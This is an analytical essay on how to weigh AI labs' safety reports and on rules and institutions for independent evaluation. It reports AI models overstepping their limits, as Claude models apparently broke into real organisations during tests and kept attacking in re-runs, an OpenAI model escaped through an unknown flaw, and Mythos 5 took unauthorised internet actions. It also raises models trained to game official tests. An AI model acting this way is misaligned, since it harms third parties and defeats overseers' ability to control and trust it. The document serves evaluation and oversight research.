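The theory that Anthropic's report was advertising appeared almost immediately. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta jokingly summed up Anthropic's message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." But the report is unlikely to have been an advertisement for hacking skill, because a company trying to impress customers would not normally stress that its model had used basic techniques. Anthropic wrote that Claude had relied on methods such as exploiting weak passwords and had not found any complex vulnerabilities, whereas OpenAI's models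 had used a previously unknown flaw to escape.

Anthropic could still have been advertising its honesty or its caution. It contrasted its incidents with OpenAI's, noting that it had found its own through internal review and that its newest model had stopped after identifying the target as real. It also judged the cause to be closer to a faulty test set-up than to an alignment failure. These statements may have been sincere, but they made an embarrassing report much less damaging.

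The evidence that Anthropic was forced to disclose the break-ins is mixed. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's announcement, and journalists would probably have asked whether Claude had done anything similar. It notified its evaluation partner, Irregular, and the three organisations on July 27, and any of them could then have made the story public. But the two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, and might never have found out if Anthropic had kept quiet. A reader would also need to know whether a law or contract required Anthropic to report the incidents, since a company deserves less credit for a disclosure it had to make.

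Anthropic changed its account in September, after a closer investigation.

| | July 30 | September |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Three | Four |
| Earliest incident | April 2026 | January 2026 |
| Main explanation | A faulty test set-up, which led the models to believe that real systems were simulated | The same faulty set-up, but also recklessness and biased reasoning by the models |
| The research model that stopped its attack | A reason for cautious optimism | Possibly lucky, since it kept attacking in most re-runs |

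Every change made Anthropic look worse. When researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points within the incident and gave it clearer signs that the targets were real, it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It also released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident.

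The revision can support opposite conclusions about bias. The first report understated a defect, as one would expect from a company that would rather blame the set-up than the model. Anthropic attributes this to its hurry to disclose the incidents, which is believable given that it published within a week of finding them. But the company then corrected the error itself, against its own interest and in much more detail than it needed to. That is hard to explain as advertising, and is the best evidence of candour in the episode.

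Outside pressure may have contributed to the correction. Anthropic found the fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. METR might well have found the incident if Anthropic had not. Outsiders had also shown that they could make such incidents public themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that on August 4 AISI reported a further incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's tests.

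The best way to separate the three explanations is to look for what a lab left out. If METR searches the same records and finds nothing serious that Anthropic omitted, candour becomes more likely. That search could be thorough, because METR's agreement gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. If investigators found that a lab had disclosed its impressive failures but held back the dull or embarrassing ones, that would point to advertising. If a lab repeatedly disclosed problems only after a journalist, a victim or a regulator had learned of them, that would suggest it had little choice.

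## Rules for running and publishing a study that work in either direction

Comparing a lab's findings with outside measurements can take years. Governments could give readers a quicker answer by requiring a model to achieve a set risk result before a lab may sell it. Readers would then know which result the lab wanted, as they do with a drug trial. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union has done this for frontier models. The remaining option is for labs and researchers to adopt their own rules for running and publishing studies.

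### What governments require in December 2026

The United States relies mainly on a voluntary framework, which began with *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House executive order of June 2. Under the order, developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

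Officials finished the framework by early August but have not published it. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that in October the government told the nonprofit Protect Democracy that every record it had found was exempt from release, including a seven-page framework dated July 31. Outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

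In his article for the Center for American Progress, Conner had already called this licensing in practice. He cites the June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, and a July 8 Axios report that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 broadly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also described the arrangement as involuntary preapproval.

Just Security published a legal objection that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit, because it would need a statute behind it and the order cites none. That may be right about a formal permit, but a lab that has just watched a competitor lose its best model for 18 days may not want to test that argument in court.

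Even if this is licensing in practice, it does not specify which result is favourable the way drug approval does. Outsiders do not know what hacking score makes a model "covered" or what officials must find before they approve a launch. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the benchmarks secret but publishing a simpler screen based on computing power or capability. Developers would then know whether they face review, but still not which result leads to approval.

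On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed a White House accord on audits and internal controls, which President Trump called "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. According to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, with no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies have until January 31 to put minimum standards for their technical controls in place, so the auditors may start before those standards exist.

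The European Union has more formal powers. Since August 2, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and order corrections (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of the most advanced models must address risks including hacking, manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

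But a provider does not need the AI Office's approval to launch a model. Companies that sign a voluntary 2025 code of practice set their own risk levels and decide which to accept. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). One of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the law complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

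American state laws on AI mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The ban covers statements that exaggerate the risk as well as those that understate it, though a prosecutor would have to show that an honest researcher could not have reached the same judgement. A similar New York law is due to take effect in January 2027.

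China comes closest to setting a pass mark. Companies must register chatbots before offering them to the public, and under a 2024 technical standard they should sample at least 1,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. The standard mainly concerns forbidden content, including political content, so meeting it would show little about whether a model can hack a bank.

### What a pass mark would change

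A defined pass mark for frontier models would make the direction of a lab's bias clear. If a lab could sell a model only when it helped fewer than, say, 5% of novices complete a dangerous task, the lab would want a figure below 5%.

It would also give the lab a much stronger motive to get that figure. Volkswagen had to pass emissions tests to sell its diesel cars, so it installed software that switched on full pollution controls only when it detected a test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. It was always obvious which result the company wanted, yet American regulators did not expose the scheme until 2015, years after the cars went on sale. A lab could do something similar by training its model to refuse the kinds of question in the official test while leaving it just as dangerous otherwise.

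Drug approval can cope with companies' incentive to hide unfavorable trials partly because the regulator sees those trials, as the FDA did with the unpublished antidepressant trials. If AI had a pass mark but no one had similar access to the evidence, readers might know better which result a lab wanted but have worse data for judging its research.

### Safeguards that need neither an enforcer nor a known direction

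A firewall is a rule or arrangement that keeps a sponsor from influencing a study or its publication. Penalties for hiding results can serve as one, but only if someone enforces them. American law requires many clinical trials to post their results within a year and allows daily fines for those that don't. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Only 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all, and the government had not fined anyone.

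Readers can apply a one-sided discount without an enforcer, but they need to know which way to apply it.

Some rules limit a sponsor's influence whichever finding it prefers. Researchers can fix the question, method and danger threshold in advance, keep the key result hidden from themselves until they have settled the analysis, report every test run, and insist on a right to publish. These rules don't require a regulator, but an outside body, such as a journal or a public registry, needs to keep a dated copy of what the lab promised so that others can tell if the lab breaks its promise.

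### Fixing the question, method and threshold in advance

The strictest version of advance commitment is the registered report. Researchers send a journal their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. Reviewers can ask for changes. Once they approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. In a study of AI risk, the plan should also state which result would count as dangerous.

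Fixing the study plan in advance stops a sponsor from moving the threshold, dropping an outcome or switching to a more convenient analysis after seeing the data. Reviewers only have to ask whether the study could come out either way, so they do not have to guess which result the sponsor hopes for.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Of the registered reports, 41 were replications, but even among the 30 original studies, only half supported their hypothesis.

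This large difference in what gets published does not show that the registered findings are more often true, because nobody knows how many of the hypotheses in either group were correct. Researchers may also choose the format for ideas they already doubt. And most of these psychologists had no company paying them, so the comparison reflects the pressure to get a publishable result more than pressure from a sponsor.

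Large heart-disease trials funded by the US government changed in a similar way. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, 2015) found that 17 of 30 trials published before 2000 reported a benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Registration is probably only part of the explanation, because better standard care may also have left new treatments less room for improvement.

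Researchers can commit to a plan in advance and then ignore it. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans and found that 58 had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. The journals had the plans but still published the papers.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that social media companies can try several study designs in private and then publicly declare the one most likely to give the result they want. An AI lab that can test its own model every night could do this even more easily, so a registered plan should list every earlier test of the same question.

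Finally, the plan itself may be slanted. Researchers at Twitter studied whether user-written fact-checking notes reduced the spread of false posts, but they measured sharing only after a note had appeared, when most of the sharing had already happened. Registering that outcome in advance would have made the study more transparent, but it would have been just as misleading.

### Hiding the key result until the analysis is settled

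Honest researchers tend to look harder for mistakes when a result surprises them than when they expected it. Blind analysis prevents this by hiding the answer. Someone adds a secret number to the data or scrambles the labels, and the team makes every analysis choice before anyone reveals the true result. The team then publishes that result even if it looks wrong.

Physicists at Fermilab used this method to measure the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. An earlier experiment had disagreed with theory by about 2 parts per million. To keep the analysts' hopes from influencing the result, two people outside the team shifted the experiment's clock by a secret amount of up to 25 parts per million. The analysts then could not tell whether a choice moved their result closer to the theory or further away. When they learned the secret amount in 2021, their result closely matched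 the earlier experiment. Most of the disagreement has gone since theorists revised the prediction, which had a fault that blinding the measurement could not fix.

*On the Measurement of Cosmological Parameters* (Croft and Dailey, 2011) offers some evidence of what happens without it. The paper examines 28 measurements of the amount of dark energy, all published after a NASA satellite team had announced a value. Only two differed from that value by more than one standard error, when about nine should have by chance. The teams that made the measurements may have overestimated their standard errors, but they may also have stopped looking for mistakes once their answer matched NASA's.

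If so, the bias pushed high figures down and low figures up. A lab's preference for a moderate finding would have the same effect, and blinding would hinder that too. The two examples show only that blinding stops analysts from steering towards a particular answer, not that blinded results are closer to the truth.

Evaluators of AI can use blinding most easily when people grade the results. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) reviewed 21 medical trials in which some assessors knew who had received the treatment and others did not. The assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect by 36% on average, measured as an odds ratio. In a study of AI help, graders should not know which participants used the model, though they may guess if the answers read like a chatbot's. Blinding also fails if the lab's staff can see the scores as they arrive.

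### Reporting every test run

Rerunning an AI evaluation is much cheaper than repeating a drug trial, so a lab can collect many results and publish the one it likes. Suppose a model's true success rate on a hacking test is 60% and chance typically moves the score by 5 points. A lab that runs the test ten times can expect a best score of about 68% and a worst score of about 52%, and it could publish either without making anything up.

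To prevent this, the evaluators number each run before it starts, record the model version, settings and computing budget, and publish all the scores. They also list abandoned runs and why they stopped them. AISI reported that Mythos Preview finished a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which is much more informative than saying only that it had finished one.

Selective reporting already affects comparisons of how capable models are. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. A company that can keep its weaker scores private will tend to rank too high. A lab that can choose which risk results to publish could similarly make its model look more or less dangerous.

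Labs can evade the rule by calling inconvenient runs "debugging" or by testing a nearly identical version of the model that the rule does not cover. A sensible rule would therefore count every run from an agreed date, including runs on earlier versions of the model.

### Publishing without the sponsor's veto

All of these rules fail if the sponsor can block publication. In 1990 the researcher Betty Dong finished a study for the maker of Synthroid, a thyroid drug, and found that cheaper versions worked as well. Her contract required the company's consent to publish, and the study did not appear until 1997.

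Such contracts were common. Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) read the protocols of 44 industry-initiated trials in Denmark and found limits on the researchers' right to publish in 40 of them. None of the published articles mentioned the limits.

A publication guarantee has to be in the contract before work starts. The sponsor gets a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to point out factual errors, and after that the researchers may publish even if the sponsor objects. This protects alarming and reassuring findings equally. Enforcing the guarantee ultimately depends on courts, but the researchers can sue without waiting for a regulator to act.

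Sponsors can still delay a report or obstruct it with repeated objections. In AI they also have a legitimate reason to remove some material, since a full account of testing a model on biological weapons might help someone build one. The contract can let a third party judge those deletions and guarantee that the main result and the threshold are published.

Publication rights for outside evaluators of AI are not yet standard. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Readers could at least take that into account, unlike readers of the trials Gøtzsche studied.

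### An example: does a model help novices?

Suppose a lab pays for a study of whether its new model helps untrained people plan a dangerous biological task, and 30% of participants who use the model produce a workable plan. Whether that is alarming depends on the comparison group.

| Comparison group | Success in that group | Success with the new model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internet and no AI | 10% | 30% | 3.0 |
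| Internet only | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Internet and last year's model | 27% | 30% | 1.1 |

If the lab calls a doubling of success dangerous, only the first comparison indicates high risk. All three are accurate answers to different questions. A lab that sells protection might choose the first, and a lab facing an export ban might choose the last. A reader who saw only one comparison could not tell that the lab had chosen it over others.

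The lab has similar freedom elsewhere in the study.

| Choice | A lab that wants "high" | A lab that wants "low" | Rule that limits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | A written quiz that suits chatbots | Laboratory work so hard that almost everyone fails | Outside reviewers approve the task in advance |
| Comparison group | People with no internet | People with another good model | Fix the main comparison in advance |
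| Threshold | Any detectable improvement | A tripling of success | Fix the threshold in advance |
| Grading and analysis | Generous marks for the model's users | Harsh marks for the same answers | Hide who used the model |
| Repeated tests | Publish the most alarming run | Publish the least alarming run | Report every run |
| Wording | "Raises success by half" | "Seven in ten still fail" | Agree the wording for each possible result, with both figures |
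| Release | Hold back a dull result | Hold back a frightening one | Guarantee publication |

The choice of task is the hardest part of a study to control. Casper and colleagues cite research finding that many tests of whether AI systems are harmless mostly reflected the systems' general ability. A lab using such a test could present an ordinary improvement in ability as a new danger, even with a registered plan and blinded graders.

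The study would also need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 20% and 30%. With 40 in each, it would miss the difference more than four times out of five, and the lab could truthfully report that it had found no significant effect.

A lab that wants a positive result can instead measure many outcomes. If it measures ten unrelated outcomes and the model affects none of them, it still has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. The standard correction divides the usual 5% threshold by ten, but it would cut a study's chance of detecting a real effect from 80% to about 50%. Researchers can defend either using the correction or leaving it out, so they should decide before they see the data.

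OpenAI faced this problem in January 2024. It gave 50 biology experts and 50 students a set of tasks related to biological threats, and let some of them use GPT-4. The model raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and OpenAI reported that neither increase was statistically significant. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that OpenAI's correction for multiple comparisons was too strict and had hidden a worrying result.

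A later trial followed several of these rules. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on 153 novices who attempted real laboratory work with AI models or with the internet alone. The researchers registered their plan in advance and kept the investigators blind to which novices had AI. On the main outcome, 5.2% of novices with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

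Those percentages correspond to four and five people. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A company could have used the 1.4 for a frightening headline or the 5.2% for a reassuring one. Because the researchers named their main outcome in advance, readers know the result did not influence that choice. But registration could not make up for how few people finished, which left the study unable to detect a moderate benefit on that outcome.

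### How far AI labs apply these rules

Researchers have started to write reporting standards for AI evaluations. Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published one, STREAM, in 2025 after consulting 23 experts, some of them from frontier labs. STREAM lists what a model report should contain about tests of chemical and biological danger, including how the test relates to a real threat, how evaluators tried to get the best performance from the model, and how people performed on the same test. A standard like this makes omissions visible whichever finding they favor, but labs decide whether to follow it, and a complete report can still describe a badly chosen test.

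Frontier labs have also published danger thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a small trial in which participants planned how to acquire biological weapons. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% and those with only the internet scored 25%, a ratio of 2.5. Anthropic had judged that the added risk would be acceptable at a ratio of up to 2.8. Although the result was below that threshold, it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution.

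Publishing the threshold lets readers see how fragile the result was. The margin of error on each score was about 13 points, and if the comparison group had scored 22%, the ratio would have been almost 2.9, above the threshold. Readers told only that the model was below the threshold would have been far too confident.

Labs can change their thresholds, however, and have done so close to the decisions that depended on them. Days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model had to meet, so that the standard no longer covered some attacks by sophisticated insiders. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under its safety framework, and said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee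 adequate protections in advance.

Some of these changes may have been improvements. A lab learns from each round of tests, and a threshold from 2023 could easily be wrong by 2026. But a threshold that a lab can revise after seeing the results offers little protection, whichever finding the lab prefers. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their safety framework within 30 days. Labs could go further, with little extra work, by reporting each new model's results against both the old and new thresholds.

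## Who should pay, choose the evaluator and control access

A lab can get the finding it wants by choosing who does the study, even if it registers its plan in advance, reports every run and guarantees publication. Evaluators have habits that show in their earlier reports. For example, one gives a model a large computing budget and finds that it can do a lot, while another stops early and finds less. A lab that has read those reports can guess roughly what each evaluator will conclude, so it can choose a favorable one without anyone cheating.

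A lab that can end an evaluator's access gets the same result more slowly. Suppose ten evaluators test a lab's models each year. Because of the methods they prefer, five report high risk 80% of the time and the other five report it 20% of the time. The lab wants findings of high risk, so it stops working with any evaluator that reports low risk.

| Year | Evaluators who usually report "high" | Evaluators who usually report "low" | Share of reports that say "high" |
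|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 68% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 76% |

These are averages, so the last row has fractions of an evaluator. If the lab wanted low findings instead, the share would fall to 32% and then 24%. In both cases every evaluator followed its own rules honestly. Someone other than the lab therefore has to hold at least some of the power to pay evaluators, choose them and give them access.

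### Pooled and joint funding

In a pooled fund, several donors put in money and a separate body decides who gets it. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced one called the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million, some of it from philanthropists. A pooled fund should work fairly well for research on a particular model, since the maker's rivals don't want to flatter it. It works less well for claims about AI in general, because all the labs in the pool may gain from the same finding. Even with a pooled fund, each lab decides who can study its unreleased models.

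Joint funding brings in a sponsor with different interests. The Health Effects Institute, a nonprofit that studies air pollution, has worked this way since 1980. It has typically received about half its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from vehicle makers. One committee of scientists chooses the studies, and the results are reviewed by another committee that had no part in choosing them. The institute publishes the findings whether or not they suit a sponsor.

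The institute has published results that each side might have disliked. In the 1990s, industry groups attacked two large American studies that linked fine particles to early death, and the institute organised a reanalysis of the original data. Carmakers paid for part of the work, but in 2000 the institute's team largely confirmed the findings. Two years later, researchers on another of its projects discovered that a setting in their statistical software had inflated their estimate of how many deaths followed a rise in pollution. The institute published the corrected estimate, which was about half as large and weakened evidence useful to the EPA.

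Frontier labs have no obvious partner for a similar institute. Carmakers and the EPA had fairly clear and different interests, so each could watch the other. But a government that funds AI safety research may also want its own country's labs to succeed. Insurers might be better partners on product defects, since they lose money if a product turns out to be more dangerous than they thought, though they could also gain from exaggerated risks when setting prices.

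### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the best experiment on who should choose and pay an evaluator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting plants had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper, the board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

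Everyone involved still thought the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing one honestly at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The researchers randomly put about half the plants under new rules for two years.

| | Ordinary audits | New audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The research team, at random |
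| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, for a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

The colleges made unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Late in the second year they did the same at a sample of plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with the actual pollution levels. Under the old rules, false readings tended to fall just below the legal limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Duflo and colleagues report in a summary of the study that auditors working under those rules put 7% of plants over the limit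 for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%.

Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two sets, they still found that auditors told the truth more often when their income did not depend on pleasing the plant.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the board kept its harshest penalties for them.

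### Assignment, payment and checking

The plants got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues can only argue from how the parts fit together and from some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own.

Because auditors were assigned at random, a plant could not dismiss a strict one, and an auditor gained nothing from a reputation for leniency. A plant could still have bribed its auditor, but checking the audits made that riskier. Checks alone would have left auditors competing to please the plants.

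The payment changed in both source and size, but the larger fee probably did little by itself. The fee had risen by only 21,000 rupees, and the researchers estimate that proper visits and sampling cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them. An auditor who only wanted the most money that month would therefore have taken the new fee and kept inventing figures.

The board that regulated the plants wrote to tell them the new rules, and it could close a plant or cut off its electricity. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the board also approved the changes being studied and was part of the study team. Even so, around 30% of plants in each group filed no audit in a typical year. Without the board, plants could have refused the auditors they drew, and the dirtiest ones would have had much less reason to clean up.

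All the plants wanted low readings, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when auditors' clients might want either result. But the new rules rewarded accuracy, and most of them would work the same way for a lab that wanted to look dangerous. The bonus formula averaged the gaps between auditors' and checkers' readings across pollutants, so an overstatement of one could cancel an understatement of another. An AI version should instead count the size of every gap, whether the auditor's reading was too high or too low.

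Independent checkers could repeat a hacking test on a stored copy of a model, much as the colleges returned to test the same chimney. It is less clear what they would repeat if an evaluator had judged how likely a model is to escape human control.

### Evaluators who refuse lab payment

An evaluator can also get its money from sources other than the labs. METR, which assesses whether AI developers might lose control of their models, has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier labs. It is funded by foundations, individuals, pooled philanthropic funds and the UK's AISI, along with a small contract from the European AI Office. But it uses a large amount of free model access from the labs.

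This policy has costs. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains that the organization has to compete with the labs' salaries because it needs people who understand frontier safety research and might otherwise work at a lab.

Other donors have preferences too. Several of METR's supporters fund work on catastrophic risks, and METR's own mission is to help the world avoid "catastrophic mistakes". A sceptic might expect METR to lean towards findings of high risk, but readers could at least correct for a lean whose direction they know.

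However, even if an evaluator such as METR refuses a lab's money, the lab still decides whether to give it access.

### Government institutes

AISI is part of the British government, so taxpayers fund it and it chooses its own tests. It has no legal power to demand access to a model, so labs still decide whether to grant it. The American equivalent, CAISI, also works largely through agreements with labs, although the June restrictions gave labs a strong reason to cooperate.

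A government's preferred finding can be as hard to identify as a lab's. Officials may want a national industry to look safe, or evidence for controls they have already imposed. Because AISI helps fund METR, agreement between the two is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups.

### Legal protection for outside testers

A researcher can buy ordinary access to a model without an invitation from the lab, but the lab can close the account or threaten to sue. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research, and not to suspend researchers' accounts for it without a fair review.

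Computer security offers a partial precedent. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and a later administration could reverse it.

Legal protection helps anyone who wants to contradict the lab, whether the lab has exaggerated a danger or played it down. It also prevents the lab from selecting the researchers, since they choose themselves. Its main weakness is that outsiders can test only what the lab sells. They could not have tested the unreleased models that employees described to Axios in November, which are probably the ones that matter most.

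### Evaluators inside the labs

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, points out that the break-in at Hugging Face began much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on how a company monitors its models, which an outsider with access only to the model cannot see.

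*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to permanent access for embedded evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by October six METR employees had Anthropic equipment and a workspace in its offices. On November 16, OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

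The evaluators have been unusually open about their terms.

| Evaluator and lab | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with internal tools | Anthropic can redact non-public information, and METR can disclose whether the redactions mattered |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with limits on contact with employees | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable |
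| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with staff whom OpenAI has approved | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits publicly as essential to the agreement. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, so readers would at least know where the gap was.

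In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will report which ones OpenAI refused. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted report. Transluce also plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's recent standard on minimum conditions for such assessments.

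These terms limit the lab's ability to hide either kind of finding but do not remove it. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would conceal alarming and reassuring results alike. OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before assessors publish, one of seven principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it also means that OpenAI may be able to announce it has dealt with a danger by the time the public hears of it.

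Several researchers think OpenAI has offered much less than Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

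Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter test of independence, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. One evaluator it names, the consulting firm Accenture, has been Anthropic's business partner since December 2025. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it earns money by helping customers use Anthropic's products, and finding many defects would not help that business.

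### METR's first reports from inside Anthropic

In the first of two reports published on November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was a large part of the reason, ABC News reported. That finding could impress investors and alarm legislators, so it is hard to know whether Anthropic welcomed it.

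According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers, a believable reason that would apply whichever way the evidence pointed. METR could still state its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to leave out, which is an improvement on OpenAI's terms for METR's GPT-5 post. But readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

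The other report shows that an embedded evaluator can disagree with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A single disagreement cannot show how METR will behave over several years of working in the same offices.

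### Two experts with opposite biases

A reader could consult two biased evaluators instead of looking for a neutral one. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) works out when this helps. In its model, two experts who both know the truth speak publicly, one after the other. The decision maker knows how each expert is biased but cannot check what they say.

If both experts want the figure to be too high, hearing both is no better than hearing only the less biased one. Roughly speaking, this is because the second expert has no reason to correct an exaggeration that suits it. If one wants a high figure and the other a low one, hearing both always helps, unless both are so extreme that neither is worth listening to. Together they may reveal the truth completely over part of the possible range, though never over all of it, even if neither would have revealed anything alone.

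Two frontier labs that want the same thing from investors and regulators are a weak check on each other. A lab and a plaintiff suing it over its chatbot would check each other better.

Krishna and Morgan assume that everyone knows the biases. A simpler example shows what readers lose when they don't know them. Suppose the true risk is 60, and two labs each shift their reports by exactly 10 points in a direction the reader doesn't know.

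| Directions of bias | First report | Second report | What the reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 70 | 50 | The truth is 60 |
| Both upward | 70 | 70 | The truth is 60 or 80 |
| Both downward | 50 | 50 | The truth is 40 or 60 |

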